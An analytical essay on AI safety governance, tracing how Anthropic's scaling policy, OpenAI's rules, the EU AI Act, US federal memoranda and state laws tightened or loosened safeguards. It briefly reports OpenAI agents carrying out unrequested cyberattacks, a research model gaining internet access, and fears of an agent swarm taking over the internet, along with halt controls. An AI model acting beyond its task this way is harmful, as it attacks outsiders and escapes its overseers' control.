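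Companies have since made this work more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, individual enthusiasts usually improvised the work. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe dedicated staff and established procedures for testing fairness, and some employees' performance targets now include good documentation. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they said their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

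Commercial demand seems to have contributed to formal requirements for explaining what a model does. German practitioners told researchers that these requirements came from clients' wishes, along with regulation, risk management and company ethics policies. Legal pressure alone has not always been enough. A few studies of regulated fields such as finance and health care found that companies formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the experts to do it.

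Reviewers also have to do a lot of persuading where formal procedures exist. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes research at a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI processes. In 2023 the researchers sat in on three meetings of its governance team, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a governance employee and a data scientist. They had planned to improve the templates, checklists and audits, but found that the more urgent problem was that practitioners felt disconnected from these tools or resisted them.

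The claim that governance speeds up launches has much less research behind it. Spencer Stuart's *The Chief Privacy Officer's New Priorities* (2025) says that the best privacy officers "drive faster launch times", but this is an executive recruitment firm's description of an ideal candidate, not a measurement. The claim is plausible, since an early warning can save a team from rebuilding a product later.

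Speed is also a risky way to judge a reviewer. Suppose one reviewer approves ten products in five days each. Another reviews the same ten, approves nine in five days each, and holds the tenth for sixty days because it is dangerous. The first reviewer averages 5 days and the second 10.5, so a company that rewards speed will prefer the first reviewer, who missed the danger.

Most of the research on these teams relies on what employees choose to say. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, while only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned confidentiality agreements. The sample may include too many unusually frustrated employees, or it may leave out those with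 the worst stories because they were not free to talk.

These studies therefore provide little evidence of how often a reviewer has stopped a launch. The nearest figure is from a survey of people who audit algorithms, cited by Ali and colleagues, in which 80% had made recommendations that were not carried out. The figure doesn't show how serious those recommendations were, or how many others the companies followed. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many launches their reviewers asked them to delay, and how many of those went ahead on the original date.

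## What AI companies promised and how their safety policies changed

Companies seldom reveal how often a reviewer delayed a launch, but AI developers publish their safety frameworks with dates and version numbers, so anyone can compare two versions and check whether the wording of a constraint became weaker. Anthropic has the longest published record. It issued the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and the policy had reached its ninth version by July 2026.

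### What Anthropic promised at first

The policy was based on if-then commitments. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 includes controls against theft of the model's weights and classifiers that screen requests and answers for content about weapons. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined and hoped to define them later.

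In a later version of the policy, Anthropic called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied pausing training and release if the safeguards weren't ready, which is about as strong a constraint as a company can impose on itself.

Anthropic's policy also contained an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research centre GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the clause, in a footnote, to cover cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

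Anthropic made smaller changes too. In its version log, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the deadline to six months in the next version of the policy because the shorter interval had encouraged rushed testing. In May 2025, the month ASL-3 came into use, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the few employees capable of this made little difference to the risk.

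Each edit had a plausible technical reason and made the policy easier to comply with. But Anthropic also added constraints in these years, including a threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme.

### The 2026 rewrite, clause by clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced much of this structure. Four revisions followed, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July.

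| Clause | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever safeguards were inadequate | Promised only in two situations that depend on rivals | Same, but Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in others |
| Rivals' behaviour | A footnote allowed weaker safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones | Stronger future safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry | Same |
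| Security against hostile states | Promised for later capability levels | A recommendation for the industry | Same |
| Trigger for AI that does AI research | A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A model that can compress two years of progress into one | A doubled rate of progress, plausibly due to AI and likely to accelerate further |
| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | Compulsory for reports that cover the most capable models and have important redactions | Same, and a trust can also order a review |
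| Protection against chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 | Kept | Kept |

Under version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic hasn't yet matched their precautions. The first will rarely apply, because leading AI companies are usually only months apart, and the second won't apply if even one competitor with such a model can't make a strong safety case. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but any company can do that, and the old policy had implied that Anthropic had a duty to pause.

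Anthropic changed its security commitment from a duty to a goal. RAND, a research institute, grades the protection of model weights on a scale whose fourth level is meant to resist theft by states. Anthropic had promised similar protection at later capability levels, though it never clearly defined it. It now recommends RAND's fourth level to the industry and puts its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that "are not hard commitments".

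Such goals can still lead to finished work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. However, Anthropic chooses the goals and judges whether it has met them. It says it needs the Roadmap partly because such work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". This is a fairly direct admission that the business case for safety doesn't support every goal in the Roadmap.

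The change to the AI research threshold looks most like the removal of a constraint just before it applied. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do an entry-level researcher's job, but that this ability was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had mitigated the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later. It still published a report on this risk for Opus 4.6, so the public mainly lost the guarantee that it would get such information.

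The new trigger concerns the speed of progress. If an ordinary year multiplies computing power by 3 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3, the combined gain is 9-fold, and two such years give 81-fold. Anthropic would therefore count progress as doubled if it gained roughly 81-fold in one year. In July the company added that the trigger would not apply if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to detect runaway acceleration, but the edit did make the trigger harder to meet.

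Anthropic still announced that it had met the higher threshold. In a filing of 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated that the report's figures implied a speed-up of 1.97, just under the threshold of 2. METR also thought that the public version understated the acceleration.

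Version 3.0 introduced these risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They assess the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff can use. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic says that its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has probably not crossed the threshold by itself, so it is unclear whether the November declaration makes review mandatory. METR's access shows, however, that Anthropic sometimes allows more review than its policy requires.

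Later revisions strengthened some checks and weakened others. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, gained the power to order an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also disclose every redaction. But version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each report, and version 3.4 calls only for internal feedback. All staff with regular clearance could previously read the unredacted reports, but now Anthropic only has to show them to at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material.

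### Anthropic's reasons and the reaction

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. Second, politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the federal government had done little about AI safety. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models.

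Anthropic's main argument in the policy itself is that if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but loosened the constraint because of what it expected competitors to do.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the pause, but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and that keeping the promise and using the escape clause would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot. They preferred an honest statement of the company's limits and noted that no existing safeguard had become weaker. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for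 safety goals or board approval before Anthropic releases its most capable models.

Other critics had thought the promise to pause was binding and felt misled. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it. The critics have a good point even if the escape clause made the promise conditional all along, because breaking a public promise damages a company's reputation even when a footnote allows it. By removing the promise, Anthropic reduced the damage its reputation would suffer if it released a dangerous model.

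### How the race to the top is supposed to work

Anthropic's 2023 policy was also meant to start a race to the top. Amodei (2026) describes how this works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and when they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

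Competition for scarce researchers could support safeguards against harm to third parties that customers won't pay for, at least the ones researchers can see. An engineer choosing between two employers may care a great deal whether a chatbot could help a stranger make a virus.

The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own experience, and he doesn't say how often interest in X led a rival to adopt it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name X to please their new employer, which could mislead rivals about what recruits want. His larger objection is that Anthropic also has to race towards more powerful AI, which pushes rivals to do the same, and that the safety standard at the "top" is still far too low.

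Rivals copied the format. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have now done so. Some also introduced classifiers to block help with biological weapons, which is better evidence of a race to the top because classifiers can prevent misuse.

### Whether the theory weakened the policy

Anthropic was already talking about a race to the top when it made the promises it later dropped, so the argument at least came before the cuts. But the company did not defend the change as a way to help sales or adoption. The cuts also do not follow a simple commercial pattern. Anthropic kept its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, which mostly protect outsiders and occasionally annoy customers, though it did give up a power to refuse while adding reports that it can show to the public.

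The theory may also have weakened the policy less directly. Amodei writes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, because a leader can do more to raise other companies' standards. A company that believes this would expect a long pause to reduce its influence over other companies' safety as well as its own revenue, so it can regard staying near the front as a safety measure. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, that careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research, depends on the same belief.

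Other companies reached similar positions without building their identity on a race to the top. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and made the company's own adoption of them depend partly on what other developers did. Two months later, OpenAI added its clause on rivals' releases. The simplest explanation is that both companies and Anthropic faced the same competition, though the three may have copied one another. The race-to-the-top theory probably made the change easier for Anthropic to justify, but competition would probably have pushed it the same way without the theory.

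The theory also failed to prevent the change. Rivals can copy a classifier without falling behind, but a company that pauses falls behind unless the others pause too. Anthropic draws a similar distinction in its policy, where it promises a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable or lower, but says it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

### Asking the law to slow everyone down

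In September 2026, Amodei went beyond calling for a race to the top and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry had to improve its models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI. The other was that, over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

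He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to allow this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law might prevent such agreements. Third, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He still hoped to encourage a race to the top, but the second and third steps imply that one company's example isn't enough.

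The second essay, published on 30 November, called for a federal law. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants the government to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This proposal resembles the promise Anthropic made in 2023 and dropped in February, but the law would also bind Anthropic's rivals. That is consistent with the reason Anthropic gave for dropping the promise.

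Amodei also announced measures that Anthropic was taking alone. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, which delayed some launches, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research on making future models more capable. Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days.

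*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the company announced the delay. Investors evidently don't always punish a delay, but the rise may have had other causes. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, and the price may also have reflected the chance of a law that would slow Anthropic's competitors.

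Amodei said that no specific incident had forced the delay. The revised policy didn't clearly require it either, so the delay is evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never stop once it had dropped the implied pause. However, the company had come under heavy pressure. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety said Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

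In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after the first essay, Karpf (2026) said that Amodei was probably sincere but that the industry should not regulate itself. He argued that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead at the time, and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that the law requires those supervisors, and that evaluators without legal backing would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He also asked who would pay the evaluators, and argued that if they earned a fifth of what their colleagues at Anthropic did, they would eventually apply for jobs there.

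The Gujarat trial supports Karpf's worry about who pays. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the August report shows that an invited evaluator can still be critical, but not that it can stop a model. The second essay answers part of Karpf's objection by calling for embedded evaluators as part of a federal law, but it doesn't remove his concern that a leading company is helping to design the rules it will have to follow.

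### How OpenAI tightened its rules

OpenAI's policy moved in the other direction in 2026, the year after it added its clause on rivals' releases. After the Hugging Face incident, the company began pausing some of its own work. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI would pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during the second pause.

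*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November account of these changes, describes new reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about a month after it had planned to release the model it shelved.

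The race to the top explains little about OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI announced the first one in response to its own failures, several weeks before Amodei called for a slowdown. Commercial interest could explain more, because a company that can't control its models will have trouble selling them. But the agents had attacked outsiders, and the pauses delayed OpenAI's work while its competitors kept going. The risk had been easy to discount before the incident, which probably made it too obvious to ignore, both inside and outside the company.

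### Restraint outside the frameworks

One of Anthropic's most expensive decisions in 2026 had little to do with its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February the US Defense Department asked the company to allow any lawful use of Claude. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, two days after version 3.0 of the policy took effect, to give up limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government then told federal agencies to stop using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

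Anthropic had defended these limits as a matter of principle, and it kept them at a cost in the same week that it dropped the implied pause. This is slight evidence that safeguards last longer when a company defends them on moral grounds. But the two constraints differed in other ways. Refusing one customer threatened part of Anthropic's revenue, whereas with a long pause it might have lost its place among the leading companies. The limits were also much clearer than a capability threshold, so anyone could have seen Anthropic break them.

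In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because it was good at hacking, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic gave up sales for a while, but announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

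Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework had no threshold for cyberattacks, and the company's leaders restricted Mythos Preview on their own judgement. A company can therefore be more careful than its framework requires, but nothing in the framework obliges Anthropic to restrict the next model that is good at hacking.

### Who can stop a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on a risk report and on any release that depends on it. Because the officer has to approve these releases, the officer can in principle delay one. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree, or who can dismiss the officer.

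The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision after it has been made. They must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that its models add little to the danger rivals' models already pose. This check is useful because it covers the excuse a company is most likely to use in a race. Outside reviewers have no power to approve or reject the report. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it, when the model may already be on sale.

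Anthropic's board could still overrule Amodei. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the trust elects a majority of the company's directors, while a company held by the seven co-founders controls just over half the votes on almost everything else. OpenAI's board can also reverse its chief executive's decision. Neither company's framework lets an outsider block a release, but the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for part of June 2026.

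## Laws and lobbying that justify safeguards by adoption

A safeguard required by law should survive a change in a company's business better than a voluntary one, because the company can't rewrite the law as it can its own safety framework. But lawmakers have often defended AI rules with the same argument companies use, that safeguards build trust and so speed adoption. This makes a rule easier to attack if it seems to slow adoption.

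### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, made adoption part of its case from the beginning. Its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) called trustworthiness "a prerequisite" for the uptake of AI and named lack of trust as "a main factor holding back a broader uptake", along with too little investment and too few skills. The Commission also appealed to dignity, privacy and consumer protection.

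The purpose of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is set out in Article 1. It is to improve the single market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The reference to the market is partly a legal necessity, because the EU based the Act on its power to harmonise market rules. The wording is therefore weak evidence that lawmakers cared more about uptake than about protection.

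Apart from a few outright bans, the Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are stand-alone programs, such as software that ranks job applicants, and others are built into products such as lifts and medical devices. Providers must check the data they use, document how the system works, make it robust and let people oversee it.

In November 2025, before most of these duties had taken effect, the Commission proposed to delay and simplify them in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, amended the proposal and adopted it as the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

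| Duty | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal, 2025 | Final law, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | From 2 August 2026 | Once standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products | From 2 August 2027 | Once standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Governments encourage it, with no general duty on companies | Companies support it but need not guarantee any level |
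| Registering systems that a provider judges not to be high-risk | Required | Dropped | Required, with less information |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From August 2026 | Six months' grace | Four months' grace, to 2 December 2026 |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned |

The new law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties for high-risk systems would have begun. Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

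The delay will have effects long after December 2027, because the Act has a grace period for older systems. If a company sells one copy of a recruitment program in November 2027, it can keep selling the program without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The 16-month delay extends this exemption to products first sold during those months.

Lawmakers also narrowed what counts as high-risk. Part of a product can count as high-risk if it performs a safety function, which the European Union now defines by the provider's intended purpose. Software meant only for convenience or efficiency has no safety function, but it can still count as high-risk if its failure would endanger people. The EU also exempted machinery from most of the Act and told the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. If the Commission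 does so on time, the change will affect where the requirements appear more than how strict they are.

Other changes made the Act stronger. The ban on sexual deepfakes covers systems designed to make such images and systems that foreseeably produce them because the provider hasn't installed reasonable safeguards. The victims are usually strangers to both the seller and the user, so the ban protects against external harm. The ban followed a scandal over images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The EU also gave the Commission's AI Office more power to supervise systems whose maker also built the underlying model.

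### Why Europe delayed its rules

The Commission gave mainly practical reasons for the delay. Companies usually show that they comply with EU product law by following harmonised standards, which turn general duties into technical specifications. The AI standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that had to enforce the law. The Commission warned that applying the law without them would raise costs and slow innovation.

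This is a reasonable argument for some delay. A small company can't easily show that its system is robust enough if nobody has defined "enough", and a duty without an enforcer may not stop anything. But the Commission also expected the delay to have no effect on fundamental rights, because the requirements stayed the same. That overlooks people affected before the requirements begin in December 2027, such as a job applicant whom faulty software rejects that spring.

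The Commission estimated that its proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million. It did not carry out a full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no options worth comparing. Its explanatory memorandum contains no estimate of how the delay would affect public trust, although lack of trust had been one of the Commission's main reasons for wanting rules in 2020. The safeguard's cost was much easier to count than its benefit, as in the companies where ethics staff struggled to justify their work.

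Officials made the trust argument five years before the delay, so it could have contributed to the delay. The stated reasons for the delay are mixed. Some recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain an EU law, mention competitiveness and uptake, but the recital that justifies the new dates is about missing standards, missing authorities and rising costs.

A comparison with other laws suggests that the trust argument wasn't the main cause. In *Artificial Intelligence*, its statement on the final adoption, the Council of the EU described the law as part of a campaign to simplify regulation, which followed two reports on Europe's economy by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. Since February 2025 the Commission has proposed ten simplification packages, covering subjects including chemicals, farming, defence and food safety. Europe doesn't regulate chemicals mainly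 to speed up their adoption, yet those rules still came up for simplification. The AI rules would probably have come up too, whatever arguments their supporters had made.

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that the Trump administration lobbied against implementing the Act and that Sweden's prime minister called for a pause. In the same period, the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win damages, so by the logic of the profit test its withdrawal was a serious loss for outsiders.

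The adoption argument may still have made the delay easier. The Omnibus left the sentence about uptake in Article 1 unchanged, and that sentence fits the delayed law as well as the original. The law's stated purpose couldn't settle whether to delay, because ministers could appeal to it on either side. They could say that the rules would build trust if the old dates were kept, or that rushed rules would discourage companies from using AI.

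### Two White House memoranda on the government's own AI

The US federal government provides a cleaner comparison. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies work, issued two memoranda on agencies' use of AI about a year apart, under presidents from different parties. The first was *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024). In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21).

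The new title drops "risk management" and adds "accelerating" and "public trust". The rules changed less than the title.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | AI that affects people's rights, and AI that affects safety | A single category of "high-impact" AI |
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Written impact assessment | Required | Required |
| Monitoring and human intervention | Required | Required |
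| Separate duty to assess and reduce discrimination | Yes, where AI affects rights | No |
| Chance to opt out in favour of a human | Yes, where practicable and AI affects rights | No |
| Waivers | Allowed | Allowed, with public disclosure |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | April 2026 |

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found the continuity "more striking than the change". It counted the public disclosure of waivers as an addition, but the 2024 memorandum had already told agencies to publish a summary of them, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Brookings also noted that the new list of high-impact uses omits election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent. The list only gives examples, so an agency could still decide that either use is high-impact, but agencies no longer have to presume so.

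OMB's M-25-21 kept the most important constraint, which is that an agency "must cease the use of the AI" if it can't properly reduce the risk of a high-impact system. This is a real power to refuse, at least on paper. OMB's later *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) required agencies to keep reporting each high-impact use individually, which makes it harder to hide a risky system in a summary.

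The new deadline weakened the safeguard in practice. The old deadline had already passed when OMB extended it by about 16 months, so agencies that had missed it were back on schedule. The Federation of American Scientists describes the new rules as a "more flexible, agency-driven model". That means more depends on who decides within each agency.

That person is usually the Chief AI Officer, who can also grant waivers. In its fact sheet on the memorandum, the White House (2025) redefined these officers as "change agents and AI advocates" who would no longer oversee "layers of bureaucracy". They must still manage the risks of high-impact AI, but their success depends on spreading AI, which gives them a reason to waive its safeguards. Privacy officers faced a milder version of this conflict because they needed product teams to like them. The 2024 memorandum had also made Chief AI Officers responsible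 for both promoting AI and managing its risks, so the change is mostly in emphasis.

Officials also reversed the argument about trust. The European Commission had expected trust to lead to use, but when the White House (2025) announced the new policies, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, spoke of "increasing public trust through the Federal use of AI". He may have meant that people will trust AI once it helps them renew a passport, which is plausible. But if use creates trust, a safeguard that delays use also delays trust, so the need for trust now counts against the safeguard.

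It is doubtful that this argument caused the cuts. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main AI order on his first day back in office, and his administration opposed diversity policies generally. These facts explain the missing duty on discrimination better than the adoption argument does.

The adoption argument may even have saved the rest of the agency rules. President Biden's order had also required companies to report safety test results for their most powerful models, under a law meant for national defence. Trump's revocation ended that requirement, and nothing equivalent replaced it at the time. The agency rules, which were presented as a way to use more AI, mostly survived. The safeguard defended as an aid to adoption therefore outlasted the one defended on national security grounds, which is close to the comparison needed for the strongest test of cause. However, the reporting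 requirement burdened private companies, whereas the agency rules bind only the government, and that difference alone could explain the result.

### California, New York and Illinois

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of the most capable models, so the states have acted first. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model fully and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which is mainly about disclosure.

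New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited dangerous releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
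| Developer must publish a safety policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory outside audit | Yearly | No | No | No |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

Both states dropped the clause that could have stopped a release and kept the duties that require companies to document and disclose information. One would expect this pattern if commercial interests were weakening safeguards, but a cautious governor might also choose it for a technology that nobody yet knows how to test.

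Newsom appealed to public trust both when he vetoed SB 1047 and when he signed SB 53. In his veto message, he said that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He praised SB 53 as a law that "builds public trust as this emerging technology rapidly evolves". The two statements are consistent, since a bad law could earn trust it doesn't deserve. But SB 53 also concentrates on the largest models and restricts them less, so the worry about false security applies to it at least as much. He probably had other reasons for preferring it. His veto message also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, several of which had opposed SB 1047.

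In New York, the adoption argument seems to have mattered less than the wish for matching rules. Following one set of rules in both states lowers a company's costs, and the governor presented the two laws as a common standard. Eight days before the signing was announced, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which gave New York another reason to avoid standing out.

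Neither state weakened a law that was already in force. SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, but it adds a constraint that didn't exist in 2024. A large developer in California can now be fined for breaking its own published safety policy, which turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. But a company still chooses what to promise. If it can be fined for breaking a strict policy but not a vague one, its lawyers will probably recommend the vague one.

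Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California lost a similar safeguard when SB 1047 was vetoed. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described, which readers of a published policy can't do. But an audit requirement doesn't by itself give anyone the power to block a model, and the Gujarat trial suggests that its value will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

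Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 because disclosure would reveal which risks were real, so that later rules could target them. He doesn't argue that the laws would win customers. Anthropic's support shows that a company can back new duties on safety grounds, although Anthropic already published more than most of its rivals and so had less to lose.

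### What companies asked lawmakers for

OpenAI's early lobbying in Europe shows how a company can support regulation in general while resisting a particular duty. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that governments should consider licensing and testing the most powerful models. A month later, Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had sent EU officials a seven-page paper in September 2022, while they were drafting the AI Act. In the paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though people could use it for high-risk purposes. It also described its existing safeguards and objected to an amendment that might have classified systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk.

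These positions can be reconciled, because Altman was mostly talking about future models and GPT-3 was too weak to do much harm. But OpenAI was using its voluntary safeguards as part of a case against a legal duty. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Time that the company boasted about its safety work, then refused to let it become a legal minimum. The final Act gave general-purpose models separate and mostly lighter duties. OpenAI's paper may have contributed to this, though ChatGPT had since changed the debate and many other companies lobbied too.

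One of them was the French start-up Mistral. As Kraus recounts, France had proposed extending the Act to general-purpose models. About 18 months later, it joined Germany and Italy in asking for voluntary self-regulation instead. In between, Mistral raised €105 million. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". The three governments wanted European companies to compete in a global race, which is an argument that safeguards slow adoption. France changed its position well before Trump's re-election, so American pressure can't be the whole explanation for Europe's retreat.

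Companies divided in a similar way over SB 1047. OpenAI opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. In July, Anthropic had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, chiefly so that the state would punish companies after a catastrophe, or when one was imminent, rather than enforce detailed precautions beforehand. It feared that officials would misjudge which precautions worked. After legislators accepted many of its requests, Anthropic told Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but said it wasn't certain.

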